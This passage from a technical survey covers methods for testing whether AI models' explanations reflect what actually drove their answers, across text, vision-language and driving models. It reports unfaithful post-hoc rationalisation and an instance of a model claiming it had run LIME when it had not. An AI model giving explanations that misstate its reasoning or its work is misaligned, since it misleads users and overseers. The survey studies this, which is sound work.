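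Another test erased the pattern in the hidden states that encoded the expert's choice. In Llama 3.2 3B, this had a small but measurable effect on the explanation, larger than that of erasing a random pattern. However, erasing a pattern fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed the study's criterion on one measure, but the edit to the real pattern was about 3 to 12 times larger than the edits to the controls. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these models' explanations have not been shown to use the expert's opinion, though this does not show that they ignore it.

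The Causal Faithfulness score needs a similar control. Some positions, such as the last tokens of a prompt, may matter for whatever the model writes next, which would make any two grids look alike. A researcher could compute a third grid for an unrelated sentence placed after the same question, and count only agreement above the level this sentence reaches.

For chains of thought, *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the hidden states of the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning and measures how far the answer's log-probability drops. As a control, it does the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. If the two drops are similar, the answer did not depend on the reasoning in particular.

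### Choosing an intervention

Remove and retrain is rarely worth the compute for checking a particular model's explanations. Masking by label, by explanation and at random, at three levels each, requires training nine new models per dataset. That was feasible for T5-Base but would take a great deal of compute for a model with billions of parameters, and the results would still describe the new models rather than the one being checked.

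Patching makes sense for a small number of important cases, when the researcher has access to the model's internals and wants to know where the answer and the explanation diverge. Patching every hidden state for a 60-token question in a 30-layer model takes 1,800 runs for each output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends starting with attribution patching, a faster approximation, and using exact patching to confirm only the most promising hidden states.

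A simpler intervention needs only token probabilities. The researcher takes the three words with the highest answer attributions and replaces them one at a time with another word of the same type. The recorded answer stays in the prompt, and the researcher measures how far the explanation's log-probability falls after each replacement. The same is then done for three nouns or verbs with low attributions. This takes seven runs, including one for the original question, so it is practical whenever two attribution methods disagree or a low agreement score would affect a decision. If the explanation repeats a replaced word, the researcher should also score the explanation without that word, since copying alone could cause a large fall.

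Replacing words is usually better than deleting them, because deletion can leave a sentence unlike any the model was trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that earlier evaluations typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values. Masking was a milder problem for T5, which, unlike most chat models, was pretrained to fill in masked text.

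Even a natural replacement can make the prompt unnatural when the answer stays fixed. If "motor" replaces "sails", the model has to explain why it answered "windy" to a question about a motor, and the explanation may become less probable just because the exchange no longer makes sense. Eftekharizadeh reports the same difficulty. Changing the expert's choice also made the expert disagree with the model's answer, and the design could not separate the two effects. It therefore helps to include replacements that leave the answer reasonable, such as "kites" for "sails", because kites need wind too.

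## Comparing image regions as well as words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text question as input. A visual encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, which the model places before the text embeddings. The language model then processes both in the same way, so a researcher can attribute an answer or an explanation to parts of the picture much as they would to words.

When the input includes a picture, we can compare which regions and words mattered for the answer and for the explanation, and how much each relied on the picture relative to the text. An explanation can depend on the same regions as the answer but far more heavily, or depend on the picture just as much but on different regions.

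### Dividing a picture into units

Text already consists of tokens, but a researcher has to choose how to divide an image. A single pixel is too small to affect an output much. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, used the outlines of up to 80 objects that a separate network detected as units. Square patches don't require a separate network, but one patch may contain parts of different objects, such as a horse and a car.

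In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank divide each image into patches and match the number of patches to the length of the text, so longer prompts get more and smaller patches. Most of their prompts got 36.

The number of patches matters because contributions can be positive or negative. If a region contributes 0.20 as one patch, its two halves might contribute 0.30 and −0.10. These still add up to 0.20, but their absolute values add up to 0.40. A finer grid can therefore make an image look more important without any change in the model. Matching the number of patches to the number of text tokens is only a convention, but it keeps the comparison reasonably fair.

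Hiding a patch also means putting something in its place. In its tests of models that interpret chest X-rays, *CheXthought* (2026) covers the relevant region with black pixels. Air also looks black on an X-ray, so a model could mistake the covered region for a medical finding. Image-editing models can fill the gap with plausible background instead, but they may leave traces that affect the tested model's output.

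Attribution also takes longer with images. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, CC-SHAP took about 7 minutes per example, and about 25 minutes for models that process each image at five resolutions. It took around 4 minutes per example in their earlier experiments on text-only models.

### Text share and image share

A model can often answer a question about a picture without using the picture. If "two" is the most common answer to questions that begin with "How many", a model that always answers "two" will often be right. Researchers used to check for this by corrupting the picture and measuring the loss of accuracy, but this test reveals little about a model that uses the picture and still gets the answer wrong.

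Parcalabescu and Frank introduced a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy in *MM-SHAP* (2022). It starts from the contribution *c*ⱼ of each token or patch, averaged over the output as in CC-SHAP. The *text share* is the text's part of the total, ignoring signs:

text share = Σ_text |*c*ⱼ| / (Σ_text |*c*ⱼ| + Σ_image |*c*ⱼ|)

The *image share* is 1 − text share. If three words contribute 0.50, 0.20 and −0.10, and two patches contribute 0.15 and −0.05, the text share is 0.80 / 1.00 = 80% and the image share is 20%.

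The formula can distort the image share for explanations because it averages each contribution over the output tokens before taking the absolute value, so contributions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a word contributes 0.6 to each of two explanation tokens, while a patch contributes 0.4 to one and −0.4 to the other. The patch has 40% of the influence on each token, but its average contribution is zero, so the image share for the whole explanation is 0%. This cancellation can't occur in a one-token answer. Averaging the absolute values instead would make the answer and explanation easier to compare.

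### Early work on driving and photographs

Researchers linked explanations to image regions several years before vision-language chat models appeared. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a controller to predict a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video. The controller's attention map assigns a weight to each of 240 regions in a frame. A separate network then writes an explanation, such as "because the light is red".

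Kim and colleagues built three versions of the explanation network. The first reused the controller's attention map. The second had its own map, with a training penalty for differing from the controller's. The third had its own map and no penalty, and they call its explanations rationalizations. In one clip, the controller's map covered the vehicle ahead. The first two versions produced explanations such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the third produced "because it's turning to the right".

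Human judges rated explanations for 250 clips. They accepted 66.0% of the explanations from the version with the penalty, 64.0% from the untied version, and 62.4% from the version that reused the controller's map, so the top two versions differ by only five clips. The judges rated whether each explanation was correct, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The training explanations came from people who had watched the videos, not from the drivers.

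Wu and Mooney compared attributions directly in a model that answers questions about photographs. They used Grad-CAM, a gradient method, to score each detected object for the answer and for the explanation, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. The average was 0.38 when the explanation network learned from randomly chosen human explanations, 0.45 when it learned only from explanations that depended on the same objects as the answer, and 0.56 when training also rewarded agreement between the two sets of scores.

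The last increase comes partly from training on the measure itself. But scores on another check also rose, from about 0.60 to 0.70. This check used LIME to find the objects that influenced the answer and compared them with those named in the explanation.

About 30% of the human explanations in the training data failed to match the model's answers. In one example about surfing, a person could reasonably explain the answer by pointing to the waves, but that explanation failed because the model's answer depended mostly on the surfer.

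*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2023) extends the comparison to words and pictures together. To illustrate, it describes a model that receives a picture of people on a tennis court, answers "tennis", and explains that they are holding tennis rackets. The answer depends on the rackets, the people and the net, but the explanation depends only on the rackets. A reader would wrongly conclude that the model needed the rackets to recognize the sport.

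The model in the experiments, e-UG, uses one network to answer and another to explain. The explaining network receives the question, the answer, and the answering network's internal features. Ambsdorf used integrated gradients and computed the cosine separately for words and for image regions, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of zero.

For image regions, the average score was 0.52 on VQA-X, a set of questions about photographs, and 0.50 on e-SNLI-VE, a version of *e-SNLI* with pictures as premises. On average, the regions behind the answers were nearly unrelated to those behind the explanations. The scores for words were a little higher, at 0.64 and 0.52.

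Scores for single examples can be much more extreme. When the model answered "no" to a question about protective gear, it explained that "he is skateboarding". The regions showing the skateboarder made the answer less probable and the explanation more probable, so the score was 0.03. For a snowboarding question, both outputs depended mainly on the snowboarder, and the score was 0.97.

Ambsdorf also removed the inputs that mattered most for the explanation and measured how far the answer's probability fell. On VQA-X, it fell by an average of 0.61 when words were removed and 0.22 when image regions were. Neither figure accounts for the drop that removing random inputs would cause. The removal scores were almost uncorrelated with the cosine scores (below 0.2 for every version of the model), so an explanation that passes one test may fail the other.

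In one version of e-UG, the explaining network received only the question and the answer, not the picture. On two automatic measures, its explanations resembled human ones about as closely as the full model's did, but they could still be absurd. For a picture of a person riding a horse and a claim about someone ordering an omelette at a diner, its explanation was that nobody can be in a diner and a restaurant at once.

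### Four vision-language models

For more recent models, the main evidence comes from Parcalabescu and Frank. They tested four open models with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024. Three of the test sets, including VQA, require short free-form answers about photographs. Most of the others come from VALSE, where the model must choose between a correct caption and one with a changed phrase, such as a wrong number or action. Each test used 100 examples.

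The table gives the text shares. The VALSE columns are averages over its tests and a similar one called FoilIt.

| Model | VQA, answer | VQA, post-hoc | VQA, chain of thought | VALSE, answer | VALSE, post-hoc | VALSE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 88% | 71% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | 96% | 85% | 75% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 91% | 87% | 84% |
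| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 87% | 85% | 84% |

All four models relied mostly on text for their answers. The image share was 1 to 30 percentage points higher for explanations than for answers, depending on the model and the task. The increase was large for BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral but only about 2 points for mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four.

Parcalabescu and Frank report a larger shift for chains of thought than for post-hoc explanations. This holds for every model's VALSE average, but the reverse holds for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral on all three sets with free-form answers. Asking for a chain of thought also made the three older models much less accurate. BakLLaVA's accuracy on VQA fell from 72% to 31%, so many of its chains of thought led to wrong answers.

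The CC-SHAP scores, which compare contributions from words and patches together, were as follows:

| Model | VQA, post-hoc | VQA, chain of thought | VALSE, post-hoc | VALSE, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.22 | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 0.12 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

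On VALSE, three models have negative averages and mPLUG-Owl3 has a positive one. The negative averages are so close to zero that the two sets of contributions are better described as unrelated than opposed. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than the language models they tested earlier. However, the two studies used different tasks, and mPLUG-Owl3's 0.43 on VQA is higher than every score in the earlier study.

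They attribute part of the low agreement to the shift toward the picture, but that shift alone should barely lower the score. If there were equal numbers of tokens and patches, and a model spread its contributions evenly within each group, only a shift in weight between text and picture could lower the score. A fall in text share from 88% to 71%, like BakLLaVA's on VALSE, would then still give a cosine of 0.97, and a fall from 97% to 69%, like LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's on VQA, would give 0.92. The scores near zero must therefore come mostly from disagreement about which words and patches mattered.

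A single score for words and patches together is also a poor measure of whether the patch contributions match. If the text share were 88% for both outputs and the word contributions matched exactly, the cosine would be about 0.98 even if the patch contributions were unrelated. It is better to compute separate cosines for words and patches, as Ambsdorf did, and to report the text shares alongside them.

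Newer attribution methods would allow the same comparison on more recent models. *Tracing the Evidence* tests its method on Qwen3-VL-8B, first with image patches alone and then with patches and words together. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace the influence of image regions through the reasoning text to the answer and use the result as a training reward.

### Why explanations might depend more on the picture

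Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model would answer without relying much on the picture, then rely on it to explain a decision it has already made. One possibility is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model chooses an answer from the wording of the question and then finds something in the picture to support it.

A more benign possibility is that describing a scene requires the picture more than choosing an option does. When asked where the horse was in a street photograph, BakLLaVA answered "On sidewalk", with an image share of 10%. Its explanation had an image share of 36% and mentioned a rider, a buggy, several cars and traffic lights. None of these are in the question, so the model needed the picture to mention them. Even though the explanation had a larger image share, the CC-SHAP score for this example was 0.47, which is fairly high for these models.

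The method's measure of contributions also favors text when the answer is a letter. Suppose the probability of "A" is 0 without the text, because the model has no instruction to reply with a letter. The probability is 0.50 with the text alone, because the model has to guess between A and B, and 0.95 with both the text and the picture. The Shapley value of the text is then (0.50 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.725, and the picture's is (0 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.225. The image share is only 24%, although the choice between A and B depends entirely on the picture. For a less confident model that gives "A" a probability of 0.70 with both inputs, the image share would be 14%.

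The image shares for VALSE answers, between 4% and 13%, are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that a model makes little use of the picture. Attributing the difference between the logits of A and B would help. In this example, it would give the text and the picture 50% each, because the choice depends on both.

Still, the accuracy figures suggest that the three older models often relied on wording. They were right 79% to 85% of the time when choosing between two captions, but only 50% to 59% of the time when judging whether a single caption fit the picture, where guessing gives 50%. BakLLaVA rejected every caption in the single-caption task. With two captions, a model can pick the more plausible sentence without using the picture, which would explain much of the gap. mPLUG-Owl3 reached 76% on single captions and also had the smallest shift between answer and explanation.

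Both accounts are probably partly right. The older models answered by taking shortcuts through the text, and their explanations included visual details that would have required the picture anyway. Changing the picture and rerunning the model is a more direct test of whether an answer depends on it.

### Swapping X-rays and removing objects

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) took 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and replaced each X-ray with one for which the correct answer was the opposite. Four systems used the image, but after the swap they still gave the same answer to about half of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Another system answered "yes" whatever the image showed, and one changed its answers without following the correct label.

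A medical model given only the text of the questions was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the systems that received the X-rays. On questions that required the image, the best system beat this text-only model by 10.4 percentage points in balanced accuracy, which gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight.

The study examined answers rather than explanations. But if a system gives the same answer after the swap, a shadow on the original X-ray probably did not decide that answer, even if the explanation cites it.

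Text can also strongly influence medical explanations. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes an earlier study that added cues to chest X-ray questions, such as a fake radiologist's opinion or a box drawn on the image. The text cues changed the explanations more than the image cues did. This is compatible with Parcalabescu and Frank's finding of higher image shares for explanations, since text still accounted for most of the influence in their models.

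Removing one object at a time gives more detail than swapping the whole picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this method to test eight open models of up to 38 billion parameters, most of them from 2025 or later. An image-editing model erased a small object, such as a backpack, and filled in the background. About 5,300 pairs of pictures passed the quality filters.

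For each pair, the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

shift = ½ × Σₖ |*p*ₖ(original picture) − *p*ₖ(edited picture)|

If three options go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the shift is 0.3. They then recorded whether the model's explanation mentioned the object, and correlated these mentions with the shifts. The correlation is high when a model's explanations mention objects mainly if those objects matter for the answer.

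The average correlation between mentions and shifts on a set of everyday questions was 0.303 for post-hoc explanations and 0.200 for chains of thought. On SNLI-VE, where the model judges a sentence against a picture, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129, respectively. Post-hoc explanations had higher correlations for all eight models on both sets. Even the higher averages are low, since a correlation of 0.3 means mentions account for only about 9% of the variation in shifts.

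The advantage of post-hoc explanations may come from repeating the answer. If the answer is "backpack", erasing the backpack from the image will shift the answer, and probably also the explanation, since it is likely to contain the same word. The gap shrank only slightly, from 0.119 to 0.110, when the researchers used only questions where both prompts led to the same answer. This doesn't rule out repetition as the cause, because the post-hoc explanation still had the answer in its context.

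Noise may also lower the correlations for chains of thought. As a control, the researchers had the editing model reproduce 500 pictures without removing anything. With post-hoc explanations, one model's answers shifted by an average of 0.035 on these copies and 0.096 when an object was removed. With chains of thought, the averages were 0.079 and 0.138. More than half of the average shift with chains of thought might therefore be unrelated to the missing object, and random shifts weaken any correlation with what the explanation mentions.

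Some models can include pieces of the image in their reasoning. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the visual and written parts of such reasoning separately. Altering the written parts changed the answers considerably, but altering the visual parts barely changed them. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards a model for including visual steps, whether or not those steps are correct.

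### Driving models that explain themselves

In newer driving models, the output is a planned path, and the explanation is reasoning text that the model writes first. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models. They edited the reasoning and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they compared this with the effect of blanking the cameras.

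In a model called Alpamayo-1.5, changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the path 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, such changes averaged about 3%, while deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler averaged about 16%. These two models needed some text in that position, but its meaning had little effect on the path.

The researchers also erased the object named in a model's reasoning and ran the model again. In every case they checked, the new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, so that part of the text depended on the image. But the path didn't always change with the reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the reasoning changed to nudging left for a different vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

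Even without any edits, Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the side its reasoning stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. Part of this mismatch may come from measuring direction by the sideways position of the path's endpoint. A car that nudges left around an obstacle on a road that bends right can still end up on the right.

AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, although changing the content of its reasoning had little effect on the path. This is probably because the reasoning and the path both depend on the same inputs, which include a driving instruction as well as the camera images. An explanation can therefore agree with an action, and even rest on the same evidence, without influencing it.

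Other driving studies find that the reasoning has little influence on planning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths as long as they had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained driving models with different inputs and found that removing the reasoning made little difference to planning performance, while removing information about the car's motion and route reduced it sharply.

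For these models, comparing only words and image patches would leave out one of the most important inputs, the car's recent motion. Motion needs its own attributions and its own share of the total, alongside text and images. Otherwise, the reasoning and the path could appear to rest on the same parts of the scene even if the path depended mostly on how the car was already moving.

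## Comparing what the explanation names with what drove the answer

Most of the comparisons so far estimate which inputs influenced the wording of an explanation. A researcher can instead list the inputs the explanation names and check whether they drove the answer. This check matters because people who read an explanation see only its wording, not those estimates. A rejected loan applicant who reads "your income is low and your debts are high" takes income and debts to be the reasons for the rejection.

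This comparison tests the text that people read. An explanation can depend on the postcode without mentioning it, so the attributions for the answer and the explanation may agree closely even though the text misleads the applicant. The comparison also takes less computation, because only the answer needs an attribution. A researcher who deletes the named words and asks again needs no attribution, so the test works on closed models that return only text.

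The drawback is that someone has to decide which inputs an explanation names. When LLaMA 2 13B explained that lobsters are marine animals, the word "marine" was not in the question, and researchers could disagree about whether to match it to "ocean". Good explanations also mention facts that don't need to be in the input, such as that wind fills sails. Counting these as errors would penalize an explanation for supplying the knowledge that links the question to the answer.

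### The procedure

1. Record the answer and collect the named inputs. Either ask the model to list the words that mattered most, or extract them from its free-text explanation. A list is easier to score, but users normally read the free text, and the two may differ.
2. Match each named item to words in the input and set general knowledge aside. Two people should do this separately for a sample of explanations, to show how much the matching depends on judgement.
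3. If the explanation names *k* inputs, take the *k* inputs with the highest answer attributions and compute the share that appears in both sets. Two random sets of *k* inputs out of *N* would share *k*/*N* on average.
4. Delete or replace the named inputs and ask the question again in a new conversation. Do the same with *k* random inputs.
5. Repeat step 4 with any highly attributed inputs that the explanation leaves out.

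In the earlier loan example, the postcode and debts had the highest attributions of the five inputs for the answer "reject". An explanation that names income and debts includes only one of these two, so the overlap is 0.5, barely above the 0.4 expected by chance. If the model still answers "reject" after the researcher raises the income and lowers the debts, but answers "approve" when only the postcode changes, then the explanation leaves out an input that can reverse the decision by itself.

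As with remove and retrain, redundancy can hide a word's effect. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting only "superb" will probably leave the answer at "positive", even if the word mattered.

### Asking a model to score its own words

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried an early form of this test on ChatGPT with 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT labeled each sentence positive or negative, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and gave every word an importance score from −1 to 1. The researchers compared these scores with those from LIME and from *occlusion*, which measures how removing a single word changes the output. They used the stated confidence as the output because they had no access to token probabilities.

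ChatGPT's own word scores did about as well as LIME and occlusion. When ChatGPT gave the label before the scores, removing the top-scoring words lowered confidence by an average of 0.27 with ChatGPT's scores, 0.27 with LIME and 0.20 with occlusion. LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation, while ChatGPT produced its scores along with the answer, with almost no extra computation. However, the three methods differed widely in which words they scored as important.

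Huang and colleagues suggest that the test may be unable to distinguish good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may be mediocre. Their data strongly support the first possibility. Removing a single word left the stated confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words when the label came first, and for 82.6% when the scores came first. In one example, ChatGPT's confidence was 0.90 for a sentence calling a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy-adventure movies ever, and it was still 0.80 after "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" were removed.

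The importance scores were coarse too. Sentences averaged 18.2 words but had only 2.7 or 5.7 different scores on average, depending on whether the scores or the label came first. When the researchers put worked examples in the prompt, ChatGPT sometimes copied numbers from them. In one example, "great" had a score of 0.825, and ChatGPT then gave the word the same score in a new sentence. ChatGPT seems to have been imitating a table of importance scores more than measuring each word's importance.

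The preprint of *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* describes a similar problem in newer models. The researchers asked three models how they had scored the inputs to their decisions, and collected 20 responses from each. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave its formulas, but in several responses it said that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a simple rule. Claude 4.6 Sonnet consistently described a rule of thumb and said it had not run LIME. Llama 3.1 8B gave a different account from one record to the next. These descriptions are also explanations that could be wrong, but none of the models had run the many altered inputs that LIME requires.

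### Redacting the named words

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided numerical scores. They first asked a model to classify a text, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. They then asked it to list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the answer. A program replaced those words with a redaction marker, and the model classified the redacted text in a new conversation. The explanation passed if the model now answered "unknown". In another version, the model did the redacting.

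The tests covered five open models from 2023 on film reviews, two sets of reading questions, and pairs of texts where the model judges whether one implies the other. The results depended on both the model and the task. The word lists from Llama 2 70B did well on the text pairs and the simpler set of reading questions, but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2 70B.

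This test requires a complete list of the evidence, which is hard to give for a long review. If ten phrases show that the reviewer hated the film and the model names the strongest three, the other seven still reveal the answer, and the explanation fails. The simpler reading questions often depend on just a person and a place, so a short list is enough. Conversely, a model could pass by redacting everything, though Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. A text full of redaction markers might also lead a cautious model to answer "unknown" whatever words are missing. Redacting the same number of random words would show how often that happens.

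Madsen and colleagues scored only the texts that a model had classified correctly. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, point out that this can discard more than half of a dataset. They kept every example and fine-tuned three open models, because those models were close to guessing on two of the three tasks. For each text, they masked either the words the model named or the same number of words chosen by attribution methods, which used attention or gradients, and checked whether the answer changed. They conclude that the words chosen by attribution reflected the model's decisions more faithfully than the words the model named.

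They also compared both kinds of word list with words that people had highlighted. After Llama 3 8B was fine-tuned on *e-SNLI*, the overlap between the words it named and the highlighted words fell from 43% to 30%, while the overlap for words picked by one gradient method rose from 45% to 49%. The training seems to have changed how the model classified the sentences without a matching change in which words it named.

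Their fact-checking results show why overlap scores should be compared with chance. When asked for as many words as people had highlighted, Llama 3 8B reached an overlap of 29%, below the 34% for random words. Random words scored that high because people had highlighted about a third of the text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 43%, only modestly above chance.

### Deletion tests on commercial models

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* applies a deletion test to Llama 3.1 8B, and to ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model scored the importance of every field or word in the two database records it was comparing. For example, if one record lists a Nikon D850 and the other a Nikon D750, "D850" and "D750" should get high scores.

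The researchers removed the top 10% of fields by these scores, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step, they measured the model's F1 score, which combines its rates of missed matches and false matches. If the highest-scoring fields drove the decisions, F1 should drop sharply early on, making the area under the resulting curve small. They ran the same test with two methods that work by altering the records. Lemon resembles LIME, and Certa copies in values from other records until the decision changes.

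The table gives the average area over ten datasets when the models scored whole fields. Lower is better.

| Model | Own scores, plain prompt | Own scores, chain of thought | Own scores, ten worked examples | Lemon | Certa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

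Lemon and Certa did better for every model, but the test favors them because they choose fields by altering records and observing how the decision changes. One artificial dataset, with 105 text fields per record, also accounts for much of the gap. Without it, ChatGPT-5 with worked examples averages 0.09 and Lemon averages 0.05. A score for removing random fields would help show whether 0.15 is good or bad.

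Some of the published numbers also need checking. Lemon's and Certa's scores for Llama are the same for whole fields as for single words on all ten datasets, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The results for whole fields are therefore safer to use than those for single words.

The models' own rankings also varied with the prompt. Kendall's tau between rankings from different prompts averaged 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. Some of this variation may reflect real changes in what drove the decision. Huang and colleagues warn that a different prompt effectively creates a different model, so any attribution or deletion test should use the same prompt that produced the explanation.

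The study also proposes Ellmer, a method that takes the fields a model names most often under three prompts and runs Lemon or Certa on those alone. Its scores were close to those of the full methods (0.03 to 0.06 with Certa), and it used far fewer tokens. Ellmer is a sensible way to find some fields that matter, but a poor way to check an explanation for omissions, because it may never test the fields that the model failed to name.

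### Checking the direction of an effect

An explanation can name the right input but get its effect backwards. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, looked for this error in three small open models from 2024. The models read real loan records with 21 fields and estimated the probability of repayment. The researchers computed Shapley values for 250 loans, which took about 440 model calls per loan. They also asked each model whether each field would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

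AlMarri and colleagues compare the models' explanations with Shapley values for only two fields, the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and the lender's sub-grade for the loan. In all three models' explanations, a higher debt ratio counts against repayment. The Shapley values were consistent with this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but for Gemma 2 9B, high ratios appeared to raise the repayment estimate. For sub-grade, the researchers found the explanations consistent with the Shapley values. That is one clear mismatch in six comparisons, which is too little to support the abstract's statement that self-explanations "often fail to align" with Shapley values. The debt ratio was also a minor input for Gemma, with about a quarter of the average influence of the loan's grade.

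The question about each field did not include a loan, so the models' replies describe a general belief about lending. A model can correctly believe that debt is bad for repayment and still give it the wrong weight in a particular case. The models also wrote a short explanation for every loan, and comparing each one with that loan's Shapley values would better test whether the explanation matches the answer.

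### Finding named words in free text

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) analyzes more than 100,000 explanations that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, gave when classifying film reviews, news articles and short encyclopedia-style descriptions. For each text, a simple linear classifier supplied up to five words that supported the classifier's own choice of label and up to five that counted against it. A program then checked which of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation, ignoring differences in word form, such as singular and plural.

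| Dataset | Supporting words cited, correct answers | Supporting words cited, wrong answers | Opposing words cited, correct answers | Opposing words cited, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Patil concludes that explanations for wrong answers cite more misleading evidence, but part of this pattern may result from how the evidence is measured. The classifier's words support or oppose the classifier's label, which will often differ from DeepSeek-R1's answer when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong. An explanation that accurately cites the words behind that wrong answer would then count as citing opposing words.

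The cues also come from a different model, so they show which words predict the label in general rather than which words DeepSeek-R1 used. Patil tested whether DeepSeek-R1 relied on the cues by removing them from the news articles. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, only slightly below the 85.4% without the same number of random words. Removing the opposing words raised accuracy to 87.7%, so those words probably mislead the model at times. Exact word matching also misses paraphrases, which may be one reason for the low figures on film reviews, where an explanation may replace a word like "letdown" with "disappointing".

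The entity resolution study also used its deletion test to compare correct and wrong decisions. Without worked examples, Claude's area was about 0.47 lower for correct decisions, while the gap was close to zero for the other two models. This difference is hard to interpret because, if the researchers scored wrong decisions against the true labels, removing a field that had caused an error would raise F1 and make an accurate explanation look inaccurate.

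### Whether the named evidence helps predict the model

People often read an explanation to learn what a model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, test how well explanations serve this purpose. Three small open models from 2024 answered questions about 1,204 Wikipedia passages, and a judge model, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The judge always saw the first question and answer, and in some runs it also saw an explanation of that answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers the judge predicted exactly.

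| Explanation shown to the judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Single word or phrase with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attributed evidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Pointing to the sentence with the highest attribution helped the judge several times as much as the model's own post-hoc explanation. Pointing to single words barely helped, which is a reason to compare the evidence an explanation names by sentence rather than by word when the input is a long passage. Making the evidence read more smoothly removed most of its benefit to the judge.

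The chains of thought helped the judge most, but they may not have named what drove the answer. The two questions about a passage can be closely related. In one published example, the reasoning states that the passage never mentions the office that the second question asks about, which practically gives the judge the answer. Hong and Roth also showed the judge one model's reasoning while it predicted a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning still added an average of 18.2 points for the other models, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that applied to any of the models, and at most a quarter came from information specific to Llama.

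## Testing whether the measurement can be trusted

A low agreement score can mean that the answer and the explanation rest on different evidence, or only that the attributions are poor. A high score can come from prompt wording that influences everything the model writes. A few extra attributions are enough to check for most of these problems. Testing whether agreement scores detect false explanations at all is harder, because it requires models whose reasons for answering are already known.

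### When attribution methods disagree

In PSCB, LIME and layer integrated gradients gave very different average scores for the same model (0.18 and 0.42 on ECQA) and agreed on the best explanation no more often than chance.

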